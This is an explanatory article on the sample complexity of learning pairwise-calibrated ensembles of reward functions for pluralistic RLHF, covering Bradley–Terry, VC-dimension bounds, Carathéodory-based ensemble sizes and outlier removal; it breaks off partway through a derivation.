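# How many pairwise comparisons it takes to learn a distribution of preferences

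## What is being learned, and from what data

Developers of chat assistants train large language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. The developer fits a reward function, which scores each response to a prompt, to many such choices, and then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. RLHF suits tasks on which people mostly agree. When they disagree, it still produces a single ordering of the responses, however large the minority that would order them differently.

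An alternative is to learn several reward functions, each with a weight, so that the weighted mixture reproduces the split in people's answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines this aim precisely and proves bounds on the data it takes. The main questions are how many reward functions, pairs of responses and annotators per pair are needed, and what has to be true of the annotators for the bounds to hold.

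### One pair on which 63% of people prefer A

Suppose that 63% of people prefer response A to response B for a given prompt. This figure is realistic, since Halpern and colleagues found that the majority side gets 63% of the votes on average in MultiPref, a public dataset with four human judgements per pair.

A single reward function scores A either higher or lower than B, which amounts to predicting that either 100% or 0% of people prefer A. The better prediction is off by 37 points, a squared error of 0.137, and more training cannot reduce that error.

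The Bradley–Terry model does better on this pair. It turns scores into probabilities:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If A's score is ln(0.63/0.37), or about 0.53, higher than B's, the model gives A a 63% chance of being chosen over B. Only the gap matters, so scores of 0.53 and 0 give the same probability as 10.53 and 10. On the usual interpretation, everyone shares one scale of quality, and the 37% who chose B did so because their judgments of quality were noisy.

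The Bradley–Terry model becomes restrictive once there is a third response. Suppose 63% of people prefer A to B and 63% prefer B to C. The model adds the two score gaps, which forces the share preferring A to C to be 74%. In a real population, that share could be anywhere from 26% to 100%. At least 26% of people must hold both preferences, and if they are consistent, they also prefer A to C. At the low end of the range, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Fang and colleagues point out that with ten responses, the model has only nine free scores to match 45 pairwise shares.

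*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proved that when the shares do not fit a Bradley–Terry model, training returns the closest available one. Closeness here is an information-theoretic distance averaged over the pairs in the data. With unlimited data, and if each response's score can be set independently, the fitted scores rank responses by how often a random person prefers them to a random competitor. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) connects this result to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

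A weighted ensemble can also represent a 63% preference for A over B. It gives weight 0.63 to a reward function that scores A above B and weight 0.37 to one that scores B above A. Each function ranks the pair with certainty, so the split comes from the weights. This is trivial for one pair, but it is hard to make the same functions and weights match the preferences on every other pair too.

### Definitions

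A compared pair is one prompt x with two candidate responses, y₁ and y₂, which one or more annotators judge. A label is one annotator's answer on one compared pair. A dataset of N compared pairs with n labels each has N × n labels. MultiPref has 9,413 pairs with four labels each, or about 37,700 labels. The other datasets in Halpern and colleagues' experiments range from 3,217 pairs, with seven or eight labels each on average, to 263,256 pairs with ten labels each. In the largest dataset, reward models supplied the labels instead of human annotators.

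The preference share is the fraction of the whole annotator population that prefers the first response:

$$p^\star(x, y_1, y_2) = \Pr_i\,[\,i \text{ prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2 \text{ given } x\,]$$

where i is a random member of that population. Nobody observes p^⋆ directly. The dataset contains an observed share p, the fraction of the n labels that favour y₁. With four labels p can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so no single pair in MultiPref could show 63% even if that were the truth. Many alignment datasets keep less than this. They store only the majority's answer, which turns 63% into 100% and makes the data useless for learning a split.

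An ensemble is a list of k reward functions r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k, none of them negative, that sum to one. Its predicted share is the total weight of the functions that score the first response higher:

$$\hat p = \alpha_1 b_1 + \alpha_2 b_2 + \dots + \alpha_k b_k$$

Here b_j is 1 if the function r_j scores y₁ above y₂, and 0 if it scores y₂ above y₁. The definition assumes that no function produces ties. The calibration error is the mean squared difference between the two shares:

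$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,(\hat p - p^\star)^2$$

The average is over a fixed distribution of pairs, each made by drawing a random prompt and then two responses to it from one fixed base model. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if this error is at most ε.

ε is an average of squared gaps, so a value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points. The same value can also come from an ensemble that is exact on 96% of pairs and wrong by 50 percentage points on the remaining 4%. The definition uses only the order of the scores, although the training of a language model also depends on how far apart they are. Halpern and colleagues chose the order mainly because it is easier to analyse.

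### A calculation by hand

Consider an example with three reward functions, weighted 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and four equally likely compared pairs, each from a different prompt. We assume the true shares are known.

| Pair | Preference share | Functions that score the first response higher | Predicted share | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.0025 |
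| 3 | 0.50 | 1 only | 0.40 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.95 | all three | 1.00 | 0.0025 |

The squared differences add up to 0.0154. Dividing by four gives a calibration error of 0.00385, a typical gap of about six percentage points. The best single reward function, which always ranks the majority's choice higher, has an error of 0.107 on the same pairs, about 28 times as large.

The three functions cannot improve on this without new weights. The current weights can form only eight totals (0, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60, 0.65, 0.75 and 1), and no other total would be closer in any row of the table.

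### Sample complexity and VC dimension

In practice the developer knows only the observed shares on N pairs and wants an ensemble that works on pairs nobody has labelled. Sample complexity is the number of observations sufficient, or necessary, to reach a given error with a given probability. The definition includes a probability because a sample can always be unrepresentative by chance.

The simplest case is estimating the share of people who prefer one response to another. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, 738 labels are enough to get within five percentage points of the true share with 95% probability. Nobody can collect that many labels for every pair of responses a language model might produce, so what is learned from the labelled pairs has to generalize to the rest. Whether it does depends on how flexible the class of reward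 functions is. If the class can fit every possible combination of answers on the N labelled pairs, it can fit even coin flips perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that it will predict the next pair.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility. A set of m pairs has 2^m possible combinations of answers. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of pairs for which the reward functions can produce every combination.

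A linear reward function, for example, scores a response using an embedding, which is a fixed rule φ that turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of ℓ numbers. The function multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds the results, so r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where θ is the list of coefficients. It scores y₁ above y₂ exactly when θ · v is positive, where v = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂).

Suppose ℓ = 2 and the two numbers measure thoroughness and politeness. In one pair the first response is more thorough and equally polite, so v = (1, 0). In another it is more polite and equally thorough, so v = (0, 1). Coefficients of plus or minus one produce all four combinations of answers on these two pairs. Now add a third pair in which the first response is both more thorough and more polite, so v = (1, 1). A function that favours the first response in the first two pairs must also favour it in the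 third, so not all eight combinations are possible. The same is true for any third pair, because any three vectors in a plane satisfy some linear relation, and every such relation rules out a combination. This also holds for ℓ + 1 vectors in ℓ dimensions, so d is at most ℓ, the length of the embedding, even though there are infinitely many linear functions.

An embedding of 4,096 numbers therefore gives a d of at most 4,096. This bound applies to one common way of building a reward model, in which the developer replaces the last layer of a trained language model with a single linear layer and trains only that layer. The bound does not apply to Halpern and colleagues' experiments, which updated all the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model. Their generalisation theorem holds for any finite d, but the number of pairs it requires grows with d.

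### Three things that "learning the preference distribution" can mean

The most modest goal is to predict the preference share on new pairs. Calibration error measures how well a model does this, and a finite sample is enough to achieve it. The new prompts must come from the same source as before, and the responses from the same base model. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues lists three directions in which a learned preference model has to generalise: to unseen responses, to unseen prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. In the theorem, random sampling ensures all three kinds of generalisation, but any of them may fail in a real deployment.

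A more demanding goal is to predict choices from larger sets, such as which of three responses people like best. The following example adapts Gerard Debreu's 1960 example of red and blue buses, which *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) retells. Suppose two responses are near-copies of one answer and a third gives a different answer. Half of the people prefer the different answer to both copies, the other half prefer both copies to it, and everyone is equally likely to favour either copy. Every pair then splits 50–50, and the different answer is the favourite of half the population. If instead all six orderings of the three responses are equally common, every pair still splits 50–50, but the different answer is the favourite of only a third. An ensemble built to match this second population would have zero calibration error on the first population's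 pairwise choices, but would be 17 percentage points off on the share of people who like the different answer best.

This matters when someone uses the ensemble. One of Halpern and colleagues' proposals is to train a separate language model on each reward function and, for each request, pick one of the models at random according to the weights. A language model chooses among a vast number of possible responses, so the mix of outputs depends on which responses each reward function ranks highest, and pairwise calibration guarantees nothing about those favourites.

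Work on choices from larger sets usually starts from richer data. *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (2023) gives an efficient algorithm for fitting a random utility model, a probability distribution over rankings in which each ranking stands for one type of chooser. The algorithm's input is the share of choices each item wins in sets of a fixed size. A model of rankings can also be accurate in one sense but not in another. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibration on partial rankings and calibration on top choices do not imply each other, though its notion of calibration differs from the one above.

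The most ambitious goal is to recover the types of people and their proportions. Anyone who had these could compute every share, on pairs and on larger sets alike. The reverse does not work, as the 63% pair already shows. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish several sources of disagreement, and at least three populations fit the figure:

- Everyone is alike, and each person picks A with a probability of 63%.
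- 63% always pick A and 37% always pick B.
- 26% always pick A, and the other 74% have no preference and flip a coin when the form forces them to choose.

A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, cater to both groups in the second, and offer a "no preference" button in the third. The developer cannot tell these cases apart from anonymous answers to single pairs, but under the assumptions of *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), two comparisons from each person can be enough to recover the types.

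The guarantees for predicting shares on new pairs do not extend to favourites or to types. Halpern and colleagues accept this and look for any ensemble that matches the shares. The functions in a calibrated ensemble therefore need not describe real groups. A function with weight 0.35 need not correspond to 35% of the population, or to any actual person.

### Three sources of error

Even for new pairs, an ensemble can go wrong in three ways, and each has its own remedy.

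The learned distribution can have too few reward functions, as in the worked example, where only eight totals are possible. The resulting error would remain even if the developer knew every preference share exactly. Only more functions or better weights would reduce it.

If the number of compared pairs, N, is too small, an ensemble with many parameters may fit chance features of the sample, and its error will then be lower on those pairs than on new ones. How large N must be depends on d and, in the known bound, on k.

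The annotators can also be unrepresentative. Four labels give only a crude estimate of a preference share even when the four annotators are chosen at random, and often they are not. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair. If experts and crowdworkers tend to differ, the observed shares reflect a population that is half experts, and labelling another ten thousand pairs in the same way would not reduce that bias.

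## How many reward functions are needed for a given error

Suppose a developer knew every preference share exactly, so that only the choice of ensemble could cause error. An ensemble with one equally weighted reward function for each person in the population would have no calibration error. That is unworkable with millions of people, so the question is how much accuracy a far smaller ensemble would lose. Halpern and colleagues answer it with the reasoning behind opinion polls.

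### A random sample of annotators

The proof assumes that each annotator has fixed preferences, and that some available reward function orders every pair of responses as that annotator does. It draws k annotators at random from the population, allowing repeats, and gives each one's reward function a weight of 1/k.

Take a single pair first. Each draw yields a function that prefers the first response with probability p^⋆. The number of such functions, T, therefore behaves like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin, and the ensemble's predicted share is T/k. On average T/k equals p^⋆, so its expected squared error is its variance:

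$$\mathbb{E}\,(\hat p - p^\star)^2 = \frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

The inequality holds because p^⋆(1 − p^⋆) is largest at an even split, where it equals 1/4.

The calibration error is an average over pairs, and the term for each pair has an expected value of at most 1/(4k), so the expected calibration error is also at most 1/(4k). The same k people judge every pair, so the errors on different pairs are correlated, but the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values even when the terms are correlated. The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses or the flexibility of the reward functions.

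Finally, if the error averages at most 1/(4k) over all possible draws, at least one draw must have an error that low. An ensemble of k functions with that error therefore exists, and 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough for an error of ε. (The published proof has one inequality between ε and 1/(4k) the wrong way round, but the slip does not affect the result.)

| Reward functions (k) | Calibration error at most | Typical (root-mean-square) gap at most |
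|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

Halving the typical gap takes four times as many functions, so a gap of five percentage points takes 100.

These figures are for blind sampling in the worst case, and well-chosen functions and weights can do much better. The three functions in the worked example above had an error of 0.004 on their four pairs, compared with the bound of 0.083.

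At small k, the bound is easy to beat. If every pair splits 63–37, k random annotators have an expected error of 0.233/k, which is 0.029 for eight of them. An ensemble of any reward function and its exact reverse, each with half the weight, predicts 50% for every pair. That prediction is no use to the developer, yet its error is only 0.017, and random sampling needs 14 annotators to do better. The theorem is valuable because it gives a number of functions that is enough to reach any given accuracy, but it is less useful as a guide to what two or eight functions can do.

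The result also proves only that a good ensemble exists. Nobody can look up an annotator's complete reward function, and finding a good ensemble from pairwise shares is a separate, computationally hard problem.

### The same result for rankings

Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues had already proved essentially the same result for random utility models in *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests* (2022). They show that 4/t² rankings, drawn at random from the model and weighted equally, are enough to reproduce the pairwise shares with an average error below t, regardless of how many items are being ranked.

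Their t is a typical gap and ε is a squared gap, so 1/t² and 1/ε are the same rate. The constants differ by a factor of 16, so for a gap of ten percentage points, Almanza and colleagues use 400 rankings where the table above has 25. They use more because they want a random draw to succeed on two measures of average error at once at least half the time, whereas Halpern and colleagues need only one successful draw to exist.

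Fewer rankings seem to be enough for real data. Almanza and colleagues also tried several heuristics for compressing a model to ten rankings, and two of them approximated every table of pairwise shares in the experiments well.

### Accuracy on every pair

Some predictions can be far off even when the average error is small. With 25 random annotators, the predicted share for an evenly split pair has about a 4% chance of being off by more than 20 percentage points. Among 10,000 such pairs, about 430 predictions should be off by that much.

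A developer might want every pair to be within some gap t instead. Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of missing by more than t on a given pair is at most 2e^(−2kt²). With M pairs, the chance of missing on at least one of them is at most M times as large. If that product is below one, some draw of k annotators misses on none of them, which happens once

$$k > \frac{\ln(2M)}{2t^2}$$

The logarithm appears because we must rule out M separate failures, each of which becomes exponentially less likely as k grows. *Light RUMs* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2021) shows by this argument that on the order of log(m)/t² rankings are enough for all pairs of m items.

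For a gap of ten percentage points, the formula gives 225 functions for ten responses to one prompt, 461 for a hundred responses and 1,382 for a million. Doubling the number of pairs adds only about 35 functions. But language models can produce a vast number of responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, and the formula gives about 115,000 functions for all pairs of them. The bound for the average pair is 25 functions regardless of the number of responses.

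Chierichetti and colleagues compared average and worst-case accuracy on real preferences. They took 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, drew small random samples of the rankings, and compared the choices each sample implied with those of the full group for every possible menu, not only pairs. The average error over menus was below ten percentage points with 50 rankings, but getting the worst menu's error below ten points took 230 rankings.

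In theory, too, menus of every size require many more rankings. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that the number must grow in proportion to m in the worst case, rather than log m. This is because an ensemble of 25 functions has at most 25 favourites. If a thousand responses are equally popular as first choices, at least 975 of them are no function's favourite, however well the ensemble predicts pairs.

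### Exact calibration

If the number of responses is finite, a finite ensemble can match the population's preference shares exactly. A prompt with m responses has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Each reward function gives a list of zeros and ones, one per pair, that records which response it scores higher. The population's shares are an average of such lists, each weighted by the fraction of people who answer that way.

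Constantin Carathéodory showed in 1911 that any weighted average of points in D-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most D + 1 of those points. Here D is the number of pairs, so m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions are enough for any number of people, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

That is four functions for three responses, 22 for seven and 4,951 for a hundred. Up to seven responses, exact calibration takes fewer functions than the 25 that the sampling bound requires for an error of 0.01. Beyond seven, the number needed for exact calibration grows quickly. The same argument works across prompts, with one dimension for each pair, so the bound for the 9,413 pairs in MultiPref is 9,414 functions.

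The sampling bound is an approximate version of Carathéodory's theorem, which mathematicians have found several times. In *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond*, Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2015) trace this version back to 1962. They also prove that when the target lies well inside the set of possible averages, the number of points needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/error.

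The better rate does not help with preference shares, because it comes with a factor of (D/r)², where D is now the radius of a ball around the whole set and r is the radius of a ball around the target that fits inside the set. All shares lie between 0 and 1, so r is at most 1/2. With M pairs, D is at least √M/2, because a ranking and its reverse differ on every pair. The factor is therefore at least M, while M + 1 functions already give exact calibration.

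### Whether 1/ε functions are necessary

Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/(4ε) reward functions are enough, but they don't prove that an ensemble needs that many. Whether an ensemble needs that many depends on which functions it may contain.

Far fewer reward functions are enough if they are unrestricted, as an elementary construction that is not in the paper shows. Suppose each prompt has only two possible responses, and a reward function may score them in any way. The k functions have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, scaled up slightly to sum to one. These weights work like binary digits, so the total weight of the functions that prefer the first response can be any multiple of 1/(2^k − 1) from 0 to 1.

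With eight functions, the possible predictions are 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on, up to 1. The closest to 63% is 161/255, or 63.1%. In binary, 161 is 10100001, so the first, third and eighth functions should prefer the first response, and the other five should prefer the second. Doing the same for every prompt keeps every predicted share within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. Three functions keep every share within 7.2 points, which puts the calibration error below 0.01, while random sampling needs 25 functions to reach that level. Each additional function roughly halves the largest gap between the predicted and true shares, so the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

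The ensemble is almost perfectly calibrated, but none of its functions represents a real person's viewpoint. The first function favours a response if the majority of people do. The second favours a response if roughly 25–50% of people do, or if more than 75% do, so it would switch from favouring a response to opposing it if support rose from 45% to 55%. A language model trained on these functions would choose responses by a binary digit of their popularity.

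The construction also requires a class of functions whose answer on each pair can be set independently of the others. With unlimited prompts, such a class has an infinite VC dimension, so the generalisation theorem would not apply to it.

There appears to be no published lower bound for pairwise calibration itself. But under each of three natural restrictions, close to 1/ε reward functions are again needed, at least in the worst case.

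Suppose first that the ensemble may contain only real annotators' reward functions. Imagine a population of 1,000 people in which any two agree on exactly half of the pairs. Their answers are then uncorrelated, so putting more weight on some people cannot make up for leaving others out. A short calculation, again not in Halpern and colleagues' paper, shows that any k of these people, however weighted, have a calibration error of at least

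$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{1000}\right)$$

For k = 25 this is 0.00975, while random sampling guarantees 0.01. So 1/(4k) is about the best possible guarantee when choosing only from real viewpoints.

A linear reward function compares two responses by checking on which side of a plane their difference lies. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (Siegel and Xu, 2021) proves that for weighted sums of k such threshold functions in ℓ dimensions, the worst-case root-mean-square error shrinks no faster than k^(−1/2 − 1/(2ℓ)), a rate that earlier work had shown to be achievable. In terms of calibration error, the number of functions grows like (1/ε)^(ℓ/(ℓ+1)). In two dimensions the exponent is 2/3, so considerably fewer functions are needed than with sampling. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers the exponent is 0.9998, so the number of functions grows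 practically like 1/ε.

Siegel and Xu's setting does not match reward functions exactly, because they also allow negative weights and planes that do not pass through the origin. Their result gives a rate of growth with unspecified constants that depend on ℓ, so it does not determine how many functions are needed for an error of 0.01.

The last restriction is that each reward function must rank all of a prompt's responses, so its preferences can't contain cycles. When there are many responses, the binary-digit trick would often require cycles. Alon, in *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations*, considers majority patterns, which are lists of the item most people prefer in each pair of m items. Every pattern, even a cyclic one, arises from some population in which each majority exceeds one half by at least 1/(16√m). An ensemble whose calibration error is small enough compared with 1/(256m)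 must therefore get most of these majorities right. Because there are 2^(m(m−1)/2) patterns, k rankings can be chosen to approximate each of them only if k is at least of order m/log m.

Choosing m proportional to 1/ε then yields populations that need at least on the order of 1/(ε log(1/ε)) functions, even if the ensemble may use any rankings. (This last step combines Alon's theorem with a counting argument and is not in the paper.) So for very small errors, no method of choosing the rankings can improve on random sampling by more than a logarithmic factor for every population. The argument gives no useful bound at ε = 0.01. With the constants above, a prompt with a hundred responses corresponds to an ε of a few millionths.

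### Removing outliers

Some functions in a calibrated ensemble may represent views that almost everyone rejects, and a developer may not want to train a language model on them. Halpern and colleagues therefore ask whether an ensemble can still be calibrated without them. They define a function's disagreement score, Φ, as the probability that it disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. Φ_min is the lowest score of any available function.

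Their theorem concerns an ensemble with calibration error ε and a number β of at least 2, which sets how extreme a function must be to count as an outlier. The outliers are the functions with

$$\Phi > \beta\,\Phi_{\min} + (\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

By the theorem, outliers have at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and removing functions can produce an ensemble with no outliers and a calibration error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

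The proof first replaces the population with the ensemble. Their shares differ by at most √ε on average, so measuring disagreement against the ensemble changes each score by at most √ε. A function's disagreement with the ensemble equals its average disagreement with a randomly chosen member. By Markov's inequality, if some function is close to the members on average, the members many times farther from it can hold only a limited share of the weight. Removing the most deviant members, up to a weight of 1/(β − 1), and rescaling the rest shifts each predicted share by at most the weight removed. The bound on the typical gap therefore rises from √ε to √ε + 1/(β − 1).

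With ε = 0.01 and β = 5, the guarantee is weak. Outliers may hold up to a quarter of the weight. The error after removing them may be as high as 0.35² ≈ 0.12, which is worse than the 0.017 that a function and its reverse achieve when every pair splits 63–37. An outlier must score above 5Φ_min + 0.6, although a function that answers by coin flips scores only 0.5.

On real data the threshold is out of reach. Let s be the average share of people on the minority side of a pair. No function can score below s, and none can score above 1 − s, because a function disagrees with at most the majority on any pair. It follows that outliers can exist only if

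$$s + \sqrt{\varepsilon} < \frac{1}{\beta+1}$$

For β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the theorem can exclude a function only if s is below 0.067. In Halpern and colleagues' four datasets, s ranges from 0.16 to 0.37, and estimates from small panels tend to be too low, so the theorem excludes no functions. The dataset with the least disagreement, which contains judgments on summaries of Reddit posts, has s = 0.16. At β = 5, a function could count as an outlier there only if ε were below 0.000044, and the sampling bound would then require more than 5,600 functions. In MultiPref, where s = 0.37, no outliers can exist for any permitted β, even if ε is zero.

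The theorem becomes informative when people nearly agree. With ε = 0.0001 and β = 21, outliers make up at most 5% of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most 0.0036. Outliers can then exist if the average minority is below about 3.5%. The sampling bound for this ε is 2,500 reward functions.

The disagreement score is also a limited test of whether a viewpoint is acceptable. If preference shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, each of the eight binary-digit functions scores about 0.5 or less, so none would count as an outlier at a threshold of 0.6. A function that matches the majority on 99% of prompts but gives dangerous answers higher rewards on the remaining 1% could score close to the minimum.

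## How many compared pairs are needed: the generalisation theorem

Training means looking for the ensemble that best fits the observed shares on the N compared pairs. Halpern and colleagues' generalisation theorem bounds the difference between an ensemble's error on those pairs and its error on new ones.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes the developer draws each compared pair from the same distribution that defines the calibration error, and draws n annotators at random from the population to label it. Each entry in the dataset has a newly drawn prompt and newly drawn annotators, so the N entries are independent.

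The sample error of an ensemble **r** is its average squared miss on these entries:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\mathbf{r}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - p_i)^2$$

where p̂ᵢ is the predicted share for the i-th pair and pᵢ is the observed share. On average over datasets, the sample error equals the calibration error plus a constant C, which comes from having only n labels per pair and is the same for every ensemble.

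Suppose the reward functions have a finite VC dimension d. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ensemble of k functions satisfies

$$\left|\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\mathbf{r}) - \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{r}) - C\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2d'\ln(eN/d')}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

$$\text{with}\quad d' = 20(d+1)k\,\ln\big(2(d+1)k\big)$$

We call the right-hand side of the inequality τ. Its first term accounts for the risk of overfitting. The number d′ measures how flexible whole ensembles are, as d does for single reward functions, and it grows slightly faster than d times k. The second term accounts for the risk of an unlucky sample, and it is tiny whenever the dataset is large enough to make the first term small. With 58 billion pairs and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.000005.

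The value of τ does not depend on how many responses a language model could produce, how many prompts exist or how many people are in the population. The number of labels per pair affects C but not τ, so the theorem holds even with one label per pair.

### Why the bound covers every ensemble at once

The earlier calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, with pairs in place of people, applies to a single ensemble chosen before anyone looks at the data. With 738 pairs, the sample error has a 95% probability of being within 0.05 of its expected value, however complicated the ensemble is.

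This reasoning fails after training, because training picks an ensemble for its low sample error and so favours candidates that fit well by luck. If there were a million candidates, requiring all their sample errors to be accurate at once would only raise the number of pairs needed from 738 to 3,501. But reward functions with continuous coefficients form infinitely many ensembles, so the developer cannot add up the chances of failure.

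The sample error is no guide to the error on new pairs if the reward functions can produce every combination of answers on the N pairs. With four labels per pair, four equally weighted functions can then match every observed share exactly. For example, if three of the four annotators preferred the first response, three of the four functions give it the higher reward. Linear reward functions on an embedding of 4,096 numbers can produce every combination of answers on as many as 4,096 pairs, which is more than the 3,217 in the Reddit dataset.

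Beyond d pairs, the functions can no longer produce every combination. The proof measures how quickly this limits what an ensemble can fit.

### The proof

The VC dimension applies to yes-or-no answers, but the errors here are numbers between 0 and 1, so the proof uses the pseudo-dimension. If each labelled pair has a threshold, an ensemble's squared error on that pair can be classed as above or below it. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of labelled pairs for which, with some choice of thresholds, the ensembles can produce every combination of "above" and "below". Halpern and colleagues show that the pseudo-dimension is at most d′ for ensembles of k functions.

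By Sauer's lemma, a standard result in learning theory, a class with VC dimension d can produce at most (em/d)^d combinations of answers on m pairs when m is at least d. For fixed d, this bound grows polynomially in m, while the total number of combinations, 2^m, grows exponentially.

In the earlier two-number embedding, with thoroughness and politeness, only the direction of the coefficient vector affects the answers. As that direction turns through a full circle, the answer on each pair flips twice, so ten pairs allow at most 20 combinations of answers out of 1,024. Sauer's lemma gives a looser limit of about 185. For twenty pairs, the true maximum is 40 out of more than a million combinations, and the lemma's limit is about 740.

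Each of the k functions in an ensemble can produce at most (em/d)^d combinations of answers, so together they can produce at most (em/d)^(dk). The proof uses the looser bound (em)^(dk).

**Adding the weights.** Once the answers of all k functions are fixed, the predicted share on a pair is a sum of some of the weights. Each threshold divides the k-dimensional space of weights along a flat boundary, with the sum exceeding the threshold on one side only. Together, the m boundaries divide the space into at most (em/k)^k regions, and all the weights within a region give the same result. The proof rounds this up to (em)^k. It also allows negative weights and weights that do not sum to one, which can only increase the count.

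Multiplying the two counts gives at most (em)^((d+1)k) combinations. If all 2^m combinations occur, then

$$2^m \le (em)^{(d+1)k}$$

and m can't be very large, because the left side grows so much faster. Solving for m gives a limit of 4(d+1)k ln(2(d+1)k).

When the preprint takes logarithms, it mistakenly writes ln m instead of ln(em), dropping a factor of e. The limit is still correct because the same line rounds 1/ln 2 (about 1.44) up to 2, which more than makes up for the missing term whenever d is at least 1.

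The error on a pair is the predicted share minus the observed share, which is the label. Subtracting this known number only moves the threshold, so the limit does not change.

**Squaring.** A squared error is below t exactly when the error lies between −√t and √t, so each threshold on the squared error becomes two on the error, and m pairs involve 2m thresholds. If D is the limit from the earlier steps, Sauer's lemma allows at most (2em/D)^D combinations. At m = 5D this is about 27.2^D, which is less than 2^m = 32^D, so the ensembles cannot produce every combination on 5D pairs. Squaring therefore multiplies the limit by at most five, which gives d′ = 5 · 4(d+1)k ln(2(d+1)k).

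The last step applies a textbook uniform convergence theorem for losses between 0 and 1 with a known pseudo-dimension. The average of numbers between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that gives, for each t from 0 to 1, the fraction of the numbers above t. If all these fractions in the sample are within τ of their true values, the sample average is also within τ of the true average.

The proof that the fractions are accurate uses a hypothetical second dataset of N pairs from the same source. If an ensemble does much better on the first dataset than on the population, it will probably do better on the first than on the second. The two datasets together contain only 2N pairs, and on those pairs the infinitely many ensembles produce a finite number of distinct patterns. For each pattern, if the pairs are randomly divided into two halves, the chance that the results are much better on one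 half than on the other falls exponentially with N. The number of patterns grows only like N to the power d′, so with enough pairs the total chance of failure is small.

### From the bound to a number of pairs

The first term depends only on u, the number of pairs per unit of d′:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1+\ln u)}{u}}, \qquad u = \frac{N}{d'}$$

Getting it down to 0.05 requires u ≈ 7,990. For 0.1, about 1,690 is enough.

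A realistic case is a linear reward function on top of an eight-billion-parameter language model. Llama-3-8B, the model that Halpern and colleagues fine-tuned, produces embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so take d = 4,096. With eight functions, as in their experiments, (d+1)k is 32,776 and

$$d' = 20 \times 32{,}776 \times \ln(65{,}552) \approx 7.27 \text{ million}$$

Multiplying by 7,990 gives about 58 billion pairs. The largest dataset in the experiments has 263,256, which is smaller by a factor of 220,000.

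Even in a much smaller case, with four functions and an embedding of ten numbers, d′ is 3,940 and the first term reaches 0.05 only at about 31 million pairs.

Part of this comes from the rounding in the proof. A tighter count, which is not in the paper, keeps the division by d and k and counts the combinations only once. Squaring doubles the number of thresholds but not the number of pairs, so it affects only the count for the weights. If the ensembles can produce every combination on m labelled pairs, then

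$$2^m \le \left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^{dk}\left(\frac{2em}{k}\right)^{k}$$

For d = 4,096 and k = 8, this limits m to about 240,000, which can replace the 7.27 million in the theorem.

| d | k | d′ in the theorem | Pairs for a first term of 0.05 | d′ from the tighter count | Pairs for a first term of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3,940 | 31 million | 285 | 2.3 million |
| 4,096 | 8 | 7.27 million | 58 billion | 240,000 | 1.9 billion |

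In the realistic case, the number of compared pairs needed falls by a factor of 30, but it is still more than 7,000 times the size of the largest dataset.

### Total error and the d/ε³ rate

A small τ means only that the sample error is a reliable estimate. The calibration error also depends on how well k functions can match the population. Halpern and colleagues prove the two results separately and don't combine them, but the combination takes only a few lines.

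Let **r̂** be the ensemble with the lowest sample error and **r**\* the one with the lowest calibration error. When the theorem's inequality holds,

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{\mathbf r}) + C \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal L}(\hat{\mathbf r}) + \tau \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal L}(\mathbf r^*) + \tau \;\le\; \mathcal L(\mathbf r^*) + C + 2\tau$$

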